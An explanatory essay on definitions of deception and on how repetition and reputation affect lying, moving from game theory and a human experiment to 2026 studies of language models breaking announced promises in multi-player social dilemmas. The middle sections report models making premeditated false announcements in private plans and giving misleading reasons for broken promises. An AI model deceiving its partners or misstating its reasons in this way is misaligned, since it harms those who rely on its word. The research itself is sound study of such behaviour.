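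Other researchers define deception without intention, which simple animals may not have. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that the traditional definition excludes much animal deception, because fireflies and butterflies have simply evolved to mislead predators or prey. A functional definition requires only that a signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. *AI Deception* (2025) applies this approach to AI systems, where the test is whether a signal systematically causes false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favour.

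Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates what a message means from how it affects beliefs. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the sender believes to be the case. Whether it is deceptive depends on what else the sender could have said. A message m is deceptive if there is another message n, which would have left the truth some chance, such that

μ(m) = p × μ(n) + (1 − p) × ρ

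Here μ(m) and μ(n) are the receiver's probabilities after each message, 0 ≤ p < 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that assigns the truth zero probability. Message m therefore leaves the receiver with a mixture of the beliefs n would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth. If there are only two possibilities, m is deceptive whenever n would have made the receiver more confident of the truth than m does.

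Sobel treats harm as separate from deception. A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. A doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis may therefore deceive a patient without damaging them.

In their 2026 article, Alon and colleagues combine belief, harm and gain in a single definition. A deceptive plan has to meet four conditions:

1. The plan is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other plan, including an honest one.
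2. During some set of rounds, the victim considers a false type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type.
3. The false belief leads the victim to make a worse choice than it would have made if it had seen through the plan.
4. The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so the victim can't recognise what the deceiver is doing.

The victim can't calculate the harm in condition 3, because that would require seeing through the plan. Alon and colleagues therefore estimate the harm by subtracting the reward the victim expected from the reward it received.

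Condition 4 suits models in which each agent has a fixed depth of reasoning, but it is too strict for other games. In Ettinger and Jehiel's equilibrium, for example, a record of honesty helps a liar even though the receiver fully understands the game.

### The same false message after three histories

Suppose Bob hides a coin in one hand each round and tells Ann which hand it is in. She wins a point if she picks the correct hand, and he wins one if she doesn't. The coin is in his right hand and he says "left".

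Ann judges Bob's honesty by counting his true and false statements. She tends to trust people, so she starts as if she had already heard three true statements and one false one. In round 1 she gives his statement a 75% chance of being true. After nine truths this would be 12/13, or 92%, and after nine falsehoods 3/13, or 23%. We assume that the game ends after the round in question, so that a lie has no later consequences for Bob, and that he wants her to believe him in round 1 and after nine truths.

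| | Round 1 | Round 10, after nine truths | Round 10, after nine falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's belief in the right hand after he says "left" | 25% | 8% | 77% |
| Her belief in the right hand if he had said "right" | 75% | 92% | 23% |
| Announcement doesn't match the facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempt to cause a false belief | Yes | Yes | Only if he still hopes she will believe him |
| False belief intentionally caused | Yes | Yes | No |
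| Misleading signal that benefits the sender | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another message would have brought her closer to the truth | Yes | Yes | No |
| All four conditions for a deceptive plan | Yes, if Bob reasons more deeply than Ann | Yes, if Bob reasons more deeply than Ann | No |

After nine falsehoods, Ann hears Bob say "left", picks the right hand and wins. Bob's statement is still a lie in Sobel's sense, because "left" hasn't changed its meaning, but it now helps her more than the truth would have.

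In this example, the false statement stops being deceptive well before round 10. After two falsehoods, Ann's count is three true and three false, so nothing Bob says affects her belief. Sobel's definition implies that a sender can't deceive a receiver who ignores the messages. If Bob then makes a third false statement, Ann begins to expect the opposite of whatever he says. If he had started with nine truths, it would have taken eleven falsehoods for Ann to ignore him.

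Alon and colleagues' first condition can also exclude clumsy lies. Suppose Bob lies in round 1, many rounds follow, and he loses more from Ann's distrust than he gains from the lie. Lying is then not his best plan, so the lie does not meet their definition of deception, even though Ann believed it and picked the wrong hand.

### An experiment in which most signals were false

Experimenters can tell more easily whether a signal was false than whether anyone believed it. This affects how to interpret the Mod-Signal game, which Top and colleagues tested in 2025 with 21 students. The numbers 1 to 24 are arranged in a circle. In each round, one player signals a number, then both simultaneously choose a number. A player earns a point by choosing a number exactly one step clockwise from the other player's. Each pair plays 20 rounds, taking turns to signal.

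Suppose Ann signals 7. If she plays 7 and Bob plays 8, he gets the point. They can swap roles in the next round, so each earns 10 points in 20 rounds if they keep cooperating. But if Ann expects Bob to play 8, she can play 9 and take the point herself. If he expects that, he will play 10, and if she expects that, she will play 11.

Top and colleagues use the distance from the signal to estimate a player's level of theory of mind. On this reading, Ann needs only zero-order reasoning to play 7, first-order reasoning to play 9 and second-order reasoning to play 11. Few players went further, and players tended to take longer over larger jumps, which supports this interpretation.

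Signallers played the number they had signalled in only 26% of rounds with another student, and in 30% of rounds with a computer partner they had been led to think was human. In every game between two students, one of them made an uncooperative move within the first three rounds. On average, students earned about 15% of the points full cooperation would have given them.

The students had little reason to cooperate, since each received €10 whatever their score. The screen also showed both players' scores, which may have encouraged them to compete. In questionnaires, 18 of the 21 used words such as "win" or "opponent", and only three mentioned that both players could gain more by cooperating. But fixed pay may not fully explain the competition, because people who played an earlier version without signals earned money for each point and still mostly competed.

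A software bug also made the computer partner mix up two numbers in 59 of its 400 rounds. The bug didn't directly affect games between students, but most students played the computer before at least one of their human partners, so it may have influenced those later games. Top and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' behaviour with the computer and with each other, though the sample was small.

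They describe signallers who played two or four steps beyond their signal as deceiving the other player, but add that deception is hard to distinguish from competitive play once both players expect false signals. If Ann signals 7, Bob then no longer believes that she will play 7, and both of them use it only as the number to count from. This is closer to open competition, in which Bob doesn't know what Ann will do but hasn't been led to believe anything false.

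The receivers' choices suggest that many false signals did not deceive the receiver. A receiver who believes the signal and wants a point plays the next number, and in games between students receivers did this in 30% of rounds. Since 74% of signals in those games were false, receivers can have played the next number after at most 30/74 of the false ones, or about 41%. A few receivers played the number before the signal, which would give a truthful signaller the point. Even if all of them believed a false signal, receivers acted on fewer than half of the false signals.

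But the signals were still informative. If signallers had chosen at random, they would have matched their own signal in only 4% of rounds. Across all the games, the signalled number was their most common choice, so the receiver's best single rule was to play the next number. A false signal could still mislead a receiver who trusted it. The experimenters would have had to ask receivers what they expected in each round to find out which pairs had stopped believing each other.

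### False signals that everyone understands

Some false statements are so familiar that they work like a code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". The servant expects the visitor to understand that it isn't a convenient time. Another example is a pair of hardened negotiators who each misstate the highest price they would pay, knowing that the other does the same.

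Sobel counts such statements as lies because the words keep their accepted meaning, but he holds that they don't deceive a listener who interprets them correctly. The same applies to a letter of recommendation whose readers know exactly how much to discount its praise. The traditional definition of lying requires an intention to make the listener believe the statement, so by that definition the servant isn't lying. Similarly, a language model that reliably announces one action and plays another need not deceive a partner who knows the pattern.

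A receiver who knows how often a sender lies can still be deceived, because she doesn't know which statements are false. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender always reports 1 when it is 1, but also reports 1 half the time when it is 0. A receiver who knows this and hears "1" correctly gives 1 a probability of 2/3. If the fact is 0, she then gives the truth a probability of only 1/3, whereas an honest report would have made her certain of it. The false report is therefore deceptive in Sobel's sense, even though she understands the sender's strategy correctly.

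Not everyone would call this deception. The philosopher Brian Skyrms makes a similar claim, that in some games the sender always deceives the receiver. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) objects that the signals in these games only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been, which isn't the same as misleading her. In the example above, the receiver rightly concludes that the fact is probably 1 but may be 0.

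Animal mimicry raises the same problem. The forum post *Maybe lying can't exist* describes a hypothetical predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey has adapted, a signal that both mates and predators send no longer favours either possibility, so the prey isn't updating its beliefs in the wrong direction. The post's question is whether the signal is still deceptive once the prey expects the imitation. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis argue that mimicry does deceive, even though the receiver correctly learns that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic. They propose a new account of what signals mean to explain how the receiver is misled.

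A broad definition can also include too much. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds that functional definitions classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

### True statements that deceive

After nine falsehoods, Bob can deceive Ann by telling the truth. If he truthfully says "right", she will probably pick the left hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a double bluff, and some senders in the brain-scanner experiment by Volz and colleagues seem to have tried it.

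Definitions based on belief can count a double bluff, telling the truth in order to be disbelieved, as deception, while a test that compares announcements with actions cannot. In a one-shot game, Bob would have to guess whether Ann was suspicious enough for a double bluff to work. In a repeated game, he can make her suspicious first and use her response to judge when to tell the truth.

A true statement can also mislead someone who believes it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend, Valentino, that week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but it can lead John to think she hasn't seen him, when she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering.

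### Are the honest rounds part of the deception?

Players can also tell the truth to prepare for a later lie, as in Ettinger and Jehiel's deceptive tactic. Definitions differ on whether the early, true reports are deceptive.

The best argument that an enemy's true reports are deceptive is that the receiver learns something from each report about the sender as well as about the facts. A true report is right about the facts but makes the enemy look more like a friend. Sobel says that the enemy in his 1985 model deceives the receiver by telling the truth. People can also deceive without making a false statement, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and an enemy who tells the truth to seem friendly is doing much the same.

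Alon and colleagues call the opening of such a plan a gambit, because the deceiver accepts a loss to create a false belief that it can exploit later. Their second condition concerns what the victim believes about the deceiver's type, so the deceiver can meet it even in rounds where it tells the truth. In Ettinger and Jehiel's equilibrium, successive true reports from a human sender raise the receiver's belief that the sender is an honest machine from 20% to about 33%, 47%, 59% and 65%. After the third true report, the receiver thinks the sender is more likely than not an honest machine.

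The best counterargument is that the receiver benefits from the honest rounds, because she does better by using the accurate information she gets than by ignoring it. Only the lie harms her, so the honest rounds alone don't meet Alon and colleagues' third condition.

The receiver may not hold a false belief about the sender either. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, the board learned nothing about the candidate from his early good conduct, because it understood that he could be an ally or a patient opponent.

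Calling honest reports deceptive also makes it hard for a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's to avoid deception. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the sender can report only 0 or 1. If the true report misleads the receiver about the sender's motives and the false one misleads her about the facts, the sender deceives her either way. Yet Sobel thinks any notion of deception must allow the sender to avoid it.

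Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the receiver's beliefs with. The candidate's good conduct didn't change what the board already believed, which suggests that it wasn't deceptive. But it did keep the board from learning that he disagreed with its policy, which would have been obvious at once if he had pursued his own. Sobel compares the beliefs a message produces with those that other messages would have produced, partly because a comparison with earlier beliefs could make a sender responsible for errors that no message would have changed. In Ettinger and Jehiel's equilibrium, both comparisons give the same answer about the sender's type, because each true report leaves the receiver's belief about it further from the truth than it was before, and further than a discovered lie would have left it.

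If deception also requires intention, whether a sender's honest rounds count as part of it depends on when he formed the plan to lie. Bob might tell Ann the truth for nine rounds and lie in the tenth. If he planned the lie from the start, the honest rounds were part of the deception. If he gave in to temptation only when he saw how much a lie would earn him, he deceived her only in round ten. Ann's history with him would be the same either way, and a functional definition would treat both cases alike.

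## Do language models lie less when games are repeated?

Ann can't see when Bob decided to lie to her, but researchers can get closer to finding out when a language model decided to lie, because they can ask it to write down its plan before it announces anything. A language model generates text in response to a written prompt, so to have one play a game, researchers put the rules and any history into the prompt and ask for a choice.

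Two studies from 2026 used the same six games, one study with a single round and the other with ten. Over the ten rounds, the models' announcements became more accurate in most groups. But in some of those groups, the models had only stopped promising to cooperate and still acted as selfishly as before.

### Breaking an assigned promise

In April 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, reported one-shot tests of nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. The games had three to five players and the following rules:

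| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill (2 or 8 per dish) |
| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay at home | Going earns 10 if fewer than half go, otherwise −5; staying earns 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteering earns 0; not volunteering earns 1 if somebody else volunteers, otherwise −5 |
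| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Own catch, or 0 for everyone if the group catches more than 3 per player |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 of 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 3 × the lowest effort in the group − 2 × own effort |

In each scenario, the prompt gave one model an action that it had supposedly announced, along with the other players' announcements. The experimenters chose all the announcements so that every model faced the same situations. The other players existed only in the prompt. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer counted as its action.

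To measure what a player could gain by breaking its promise, Shi and colleagues define the deception incentive:

deception incentive = maxₐ u(a, others' announced actions) − u(own announced action, others' announced actions)

Here u is the player's payoff, and the maximum is taken over all available actions a. Suppose five diners all announce the cheap dish. If they all keep their word, each earns 5 − 2 = 3. If one orders the expensive dish, the bill comes to 16 and that diner earns 10 − 16/5 = 6.80, so the deception incentive is 6.80 − 3 = 3.80. A diner who has announced the expensive dish has an incentive of 0, because that dish earns more whatever the others order.

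Shi and colleagues sort lies into four kinds by their effect on the player and on the group. They measure the group's outcome differently in each game, for example by the total bill or by whether the lake survives. The last column gives how often the models told each kind of lie when the scenario allowed it:

| Kind of lie | Player's own payoff | Group's outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not get worse | 72.9% |
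| Selfish | Rises | Gets worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Improves | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not improve | 19.3% |

For example, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish. One announces a catch of 2 and the other two announce 4 each, so if they all keep their word, nobody earns anything. If the first fisherman catches 1 instead, he earns 1 and saves the lake, which is a win-win lie. If he catches none, he still earns nothing but the others keep their fish, which is an altruistic lie. The diner who promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one told a selfish lie.

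These labels assume that everyone else does what they announced. If a player withdraws an offer to volunteer when nobody else has offered, the lie counts as sabotage, since everyone then loses 5. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the player may have hoped somebody else would step in.

On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

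A model that ignored its own announcements would break its promises at a similar rate. Its choice would match half of the announcements assigned to it in a game with two actions, and one in six in a game with six actions. Across three games of each type, it would break its promise in 66.7% of scenarios, the same rate as GPT-5-mini. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 broke half of its promises, as it would if it always ordered the expensive dish.

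The 56.6% therefore shows that the models often didn't act on the announcements they were assigned, but not that they were trying to mislead anyone. The game had no other players to mislead.

The models' written reasoning seldom mentions deception. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In about 50% of cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. In another 4% it mentioned the announcement but not the change, and in 30% it acknowledged the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering". Only 16% received one of the two highest ratings, for openly describing a broken promise or for strategic reasoning. GPT-5-mini's reasoning left out the announcement for 83% of its broken promises, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

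This is weak evidence about what the models took into account, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. The reasons they gave can also be misleading. In one case, the experimenters chose Claude Sonnet 4.5's announcement, which said that it would catch no fish. The model then caught five, and wrote that it had made the announcement to encourage the others to catch more.

### Ten rounds with a private plan

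In July 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, reported a repeated version with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Five agents played ten rounds together, and the researchers ran 20 such groups for each combination of game and models. A round had four steps:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would say.
2. The agents made public announcements in a fixed order, and each could see the earlier ones.
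3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.
4. Each agent learned what everyone had announced, done and earned. It then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short written assessment, which went into its planning prompt for the next round.

Shi and colleagues use the agent's written plan to separate two kinds of broken announcement. When an agent announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, its lie was premeditated if it had planned to order the expensive dish, and the deviation was impulsive if it had planned to order the cheap one.

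In groups where all five agents used the same model, the agents broke the following shares of their announcements in the first and last rounds:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| El Farol Bar | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
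| Public Goods | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Weakest Link | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

The average of the 18 rates fell from 70% in round one to 50% in round two and 44% in round ten. Most of the decline came by round two, when the agents had seen only one outcome. The rate dropped by more than five percentage points in ten of the 18 cases, stayed roughly level in seven and rose clearly in one.

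Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in lying over time. In the first, lying stays common. GPT-5.2 acted against 90% to 100% of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama acted against at least 95% in the El Farol Bar.

In other cases, lying drops quickly. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2's rate fell more slowly in the Public Goods game, from 97% to 62%, then to 33%, and reached 11% in round five.

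Lying can also decline gradually. In the Tragedy of the Commons, Claude's lying rate fell from 95% to 35% over the first six rounds and then stayed near 40%. Llama's rate in the Weakest Link game fell from 72% to 12% in five rounds.

The only clear increase was for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10% in round one to 33% in round four and 38% in round six. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to let others volunteer. If so, this did not help it, because its average payoff fell from −0.12 to −1.53. These payoffs imply that the share of groups in which nobody volunteered rose from at most 16% in the first round to at least 30% in the last.

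About four in five broken announcements across all 18 cases were premeditated. In the Diner's Dilemma, nearly all of the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke were premeditated, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's were. An agent in that game may break its word without deception if it sincerely announces that it will volunteer, then hears another agent make the same offer and decides that it doesn't need to.

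The plans may make lying look more deliberate than it was. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two can differ. When the agent chose its action, the prompt also included its earlier plan, which may have encouraged the agent to follow it. Shi and colleagues call the premeditation "self-reported", since a written plan need not reflect how a model reaches its choice.

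### True announcements and selfish actions

A falling rate of broken announcements doesn't necessarily mean that players are cooperating more. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's groups all promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. From the second round on, they were more honest, mostly announcing the expensive dish and then ordering it. They earned an average of 2.00 or 2.01 in every round, which is what diners earn when all of them order the expensive dish.

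Agents that kept their word in the Public Goods game did not always cooperate. By round ten, agents using GPT-5.2 and those using Claude both kept more than 90% of their announcements. But the GPT-5.2 agents contributed less than 0.1 tokens each on average, while the Claude agents contributed about 2.1, up from nothing in round one. These contributions are calculated from the payoffs, since each group's average payoff is 5 points plus half of its average contribution.

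Agents can also cooperate while making false announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama's groups broke 98% of their announcements, about as many as GPT-5.2's groups. But the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated almost fully and earned an average of 2.99. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so they didn't cooperate at all and earned 2.00.

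The four kinds of lie from the one-shot study don't describe Llama's behaviour well either. If the other four diners really ordered the expensive dish, an agent that switched to the cheap one would lower its own payoff from 2.00 to −1.80 and reduce the total bill, so its lie would count as altruistic. But all five switched, so each gained.

The Llama agents gave each other an average trust score of only 1.07, where 1 means the other player will definitely defect or lie. An agent that expected its partners to do the opposite of what they announced would have predicted their orders almost perfectly. The single trust score could not distinguish unreliable announcements from harmful actions.

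Trust scores can mislead in the other direction too. In groups of one GPT-5.2 agent and four Claude agents, every agent ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned about 2.00. In round one they falsely announced the cheap dish about 90% of the time, but by round four they truthfully announced the expensive one. Shi and colleagues report that trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0. The agents had learned to believe each other's announcements of selfish behaviour, but nobody was better off.

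Agents can also believe others' promises while breaking their own. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but nobody did in any of the 20 groups, so everyone lost 5. After that round, at least one agent per group usually volunteered, so the average payoff rose to about zero and stayed there, even though the agents still went against most of their announcements.

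### Groups with different models

Agents that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which can cancel out, as they did for the Llama diners. When different models play together, these mistakes can leave one agent much worse off. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues found that the gap appeared in the first round and did not close over the ten rounds.

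We can also infer what the agents ordered from these payoffs. If one diner orders the cheap dish and four order the expensive one, the first earns −1.80 and the others earn 3.20 each. If all five order the expensive dish, each earns 2. The averages of 0.02 for the Llama agent and 2.62 for the Claude agents are what we would expect if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds.

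Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models treat announcements. In their view, Llama acts as if announcements were commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when the others promise to do the same, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish anyway.

The study's other figures fit this explanation only partly. When one Llama agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, about 79% of the GPT-5.2 agents' announcements were false, yet the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in only about 31% of rounds. It scored 0.82 on average, compared with 2.37 for the others. The Llama agent did worse with Claude agents, even though only about 14% of their announcements were false and they usually announced the expensive dish openly. If false promises were its main problem, it should have done worse with the GPT-5.2 agents. It may instead have kept its habit of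 announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which works only if the other agents do the same.

The Llama agent's average fell further when it announced last, to −0.10 with Claude and 0.23 with GPT-5.2, even though it had heard everyone else's announcement.

The models' relative success also depended on the size of the minority. With two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents, which would not be expected if Llama's trust explained the results. With two Llama agents and three Claude agents, the Llama agents again earned much less. Exploitation was also far weaker in games where selfish players did not benefit directly from others' cooperation.

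### Learning from the past or caring about the future

At first sight, the two studies suggest that repetition slightly reduces lying. The models broke 56.6% of their promises in the one-shot study, and the average across all rounds of the single-model groups in the repeated study was about 49%. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the studies differ in several other ways:

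| | One-shot study | Repeated study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick |
| Announcements | Assigned by the experimenters | Written by the agents |
| Other players | Described in the prompt | Four agents that respond |
| Private plan | None | Written before the announcement |

The two studies tested different models. Also, a model that writes its own announcement can avoid making a false one by announcing the move it already plans to make, while a model that is assigned an announcement may have to choose between following it and getting a higher payoff.

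The first round of the repeated study is a better baseline because it used the same models, games and prompts as the later rounds, but the agents had no history. The average rate fell from 70% in that round to 44%.

This fall doesn't show that the agents were protecting their reputations for later rounds, since they may not have known there would be any. None of the prompts printed in the study's appendix gives the number of rounds or states that another will follow. The planning prompt describes only the steps of the current round, though from round two on it refers to "previous interactions". The prompt for the trust scores states that a round has just ended. An agent could guess from these hints, and from the request for trust scores, that the game would continue, but it couldn't tell for how long.

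The results from the last round fit this reading. The average rate of lying fell slightly, from 46% in round nine to 44% in round ten. It should have risen if the agents had known when the game would end and had been honest only for the sake of later rounds.

Concern for the future would also have to be strong to sustain cooperation in the Diner's Dilemma. A diner who defects against four cooperators earns 6.80 instead of 3.00, and if everyone then orders the expensive dish for ever, earns 2.00 a round. By the earlier formula for the grim trigger, cooperation pays only if the chance of another round is at least

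(6.80 − 3.00) ÷ (6.80 − 2.00) = 0.79

An agent that had to guess whether there would be another round might well put the chance lower than this.

The repeated study is therefore better evidence about learning from history than about reputation. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same models prompts that differ only in whether they say the game will end after one round or will probably continue. If the models told that it will probably continue lied less in the first round, their honesty could not come from anything they had learned about their partners.

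### Repeated games with a stated length

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues told each model that it would play ten rounds with the same player. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which were already old when the article appeared. They could not exchange messages, so the experiment tested how they responded to the other player's actions rather than whether they kept promises.

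In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the rest. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points, and defecting against a cooperator earned 10. GPT-4 finished with 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by always cooperating.

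This refusal to forgive raised GPT-4's score because the program never retaliated. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when Akata and colleagues told it in advance exactly how the program would behave. When told instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. Its response depended partly on whether it had a reason to treat the defection as an accident.

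GPT-4 also had trouble using what it could predict about a partner. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only if they choose the same activity, but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even with a partner that alternated, so they coordinated in only half the rounds. It could predict the partner's moves, and it coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict each move before choosing its own. An agent may therefore recognise a pattern in earlier rounds but not act on it unless prompted.

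These players knew which round was the last, so by the backward argument selfish ones should defect in every round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by deciding at random after each round whether the game would continue. All six recent models it tested defected throughout in one-shot social dilemmas. Repetition led to some cooperation, though much less when partners changed, and the models mostly justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. This is better evidence that the prospect of future rounds affects language models' actions, but it does not cover their promises.

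Messages can also make a model's actions easier to predict. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round, two-action games in pairs, without telling them how long the games would last. Without messages, the agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each could send its partner a non-binding sentence before every round, this fell to 18.9%, and cooperation became more common. The effect varied between models. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agents kept their promises, because an agent that lies in the same way every round also acts consistently.

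Results like these are a poor guide to how people would behave. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a 2026 comparison of twelve models, only three reproduced the decline in cooperation that people show in a repeated dilemma.

These results may also be a poor guide to newer models. The most recent models in the two promise-breaking studies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from before mid-2026, and no comparable study of later models seems to have appeared. Rates vary from 0% to almost 100% between games and models, so it is hard to predict what such a study would find.

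## What happens when partners change and reputations travel?

If Bob cheats Ann and then moves on to trade with Carol, Ann knows from experience what he is like, but Carol has to rely on records or gossip. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as the difference between one person's memory and a group's collective memory. Researchers call it direct reciprocity when people cooperate because their partner may repay them, and indirect reciprocity when people cooperate because third parties will hear about it.

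A record can give strangers some of the incentives of a repeated game. Suppose Bob plays the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner in every round, and there is always a 3/4 chance that he will play another. Each partner cooperates unless she knows that he has defected before. If he has, she finds out with probability q. If Bob always cooperates, he earns 3 points in each of four rounds on average, or 12 in total. If he always defects, he earns 5 in the first round. In each of the three later rounds he gets 5 from a partner who hasn't heard about him and 1 from a partner who has, so his expected total is

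5 + 3 × [5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q] = 20 − 12q

Cooperation is therefore worthwhile for Bob if q is at least 2/3. If q is 1, he has the same incentives as he would with one lasting partner who never forgives a defection. If q is 0, he has the same incentives as in a series of one-shot games.

The example assumes that Bob's partners cooperate with anyone who has a good reputation, but a selfish partner who plays only once would defect. Economists usually avoid this problem by studying newcomers who only decide whether to trust someone, as a shop's customers do. Biologists tend to study groups in which everyone has a reputation to protect.

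### A firm that can keep or break its word

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that serves a long series of customers, each of whom buys once. In each round, the firm privately learns whether high quality will be cheap or expensive to produce, and announces the quality it intends to supply. It then chooses the actual quality while the customer decides whether to trust the firm.

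| Quality supplied | If the customer trusts the firm | If the customer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| High, when cheap | Firm 1, customer 2 | Firm −1, customer 0 |
| High, when expensive | Firm −1, customer 2 | Firm −3, customer 0 |
| Low | Firm 2, customer −2 | Firm 0, customer 0 |

In a one-shot game, low quality earns the firm more whatever the customer does. The customer therefore doesn't trust it, and both get 0.

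Suppose high quality is cheap 80% of the time. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality earns 1 when it is cheap and loses 1 when it is expensive, an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 a round. A firm with a reputation for honesty can announce low quality when high quality is expensive. It then makes no sale but avoids the loss, so it averages 0.8. Customers do slightly worse with the honest firm, averaging 1.6 a round instead of 2.

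Customers don't know whether the firm is an honest type, which always does what it announces, or an opportunist. A newcomer sees the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier round, but not the firm's costs or its past announcements.

A firm may gain nothing from a perfect record of keeping its promises. If customers believe that only an opportunist would promise high quality, an honest firm can't gain by promising it. The firm announces low quality in every round, keeps its word and earns 0. Customers never find out whether it would have kept a promise of high quality.

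Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm can supply rules this out. Suppose the firm can supply only high quality in 1% of rounds, perhaps because of an inspection, and only low quality in another 1%, perhaps because a worker is ill. An honest firm must then sometimes announce high quality, so customers can't treat that announcement as proof of dishonesty. A sufficiently patient firm then earns at least 0.778 a round in every equilibrium.

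The proof shows that the firm can meet only a limited number of sceptical customers. In this game, a customer distrusts a promise of high quality only if she thinks the firm will probably break it. If the firm keeps it, later customers should think better of the firm. In a simplified case where honest and opportunistic firms promise high quality equally often, each promise kept to a sceptic at least doubles the probability that the firm is honest. Six such promises raise it from 1% to at least 64%, enough for the next customer to trust the firm. The guarantee also covers opportunistic firms, since they can copy an honest one.

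### When future credibility can't replace commitment

A sender may prefer to lie some of the time and still be believed. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) gives the example of a construction firm that needs a mayor's permission for its projects. One project in three is good for the city. The mayor gains 1 by approving a good project and loses 1 by approving a bad one, while the firm gains 1 from any approval. The firm knows which projects are good and advises the mayor to approve or reject each one.

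| Firm's policy | Firm's average | Mayor's average |
|---|---|---|
| Random advice, which the mayor ignores | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend only good projects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all good projects and half of the bad ones | 2/3 | 0 |

Under the last policy, half of the recommended projects are good, so the mayor is only just willing to approve them. A firm that could commit in advance would choose this policy. In a one-shot game without commitment, the mayor ignores the advice because the firm would recommend every bad project too.

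Now suppose the firm faces a series of mayors who each serve one term. Each new mayor sees all past advice and whether every past project was good. If one lie would make all future mayors ignore the firm, honesty pays when

δ ÷ [3 × (1 − δ)] > 1, which means δ > 3/4

The left-hand side is the value of future approvals to an honest firm, and the 1 is what it gains from a single lie.

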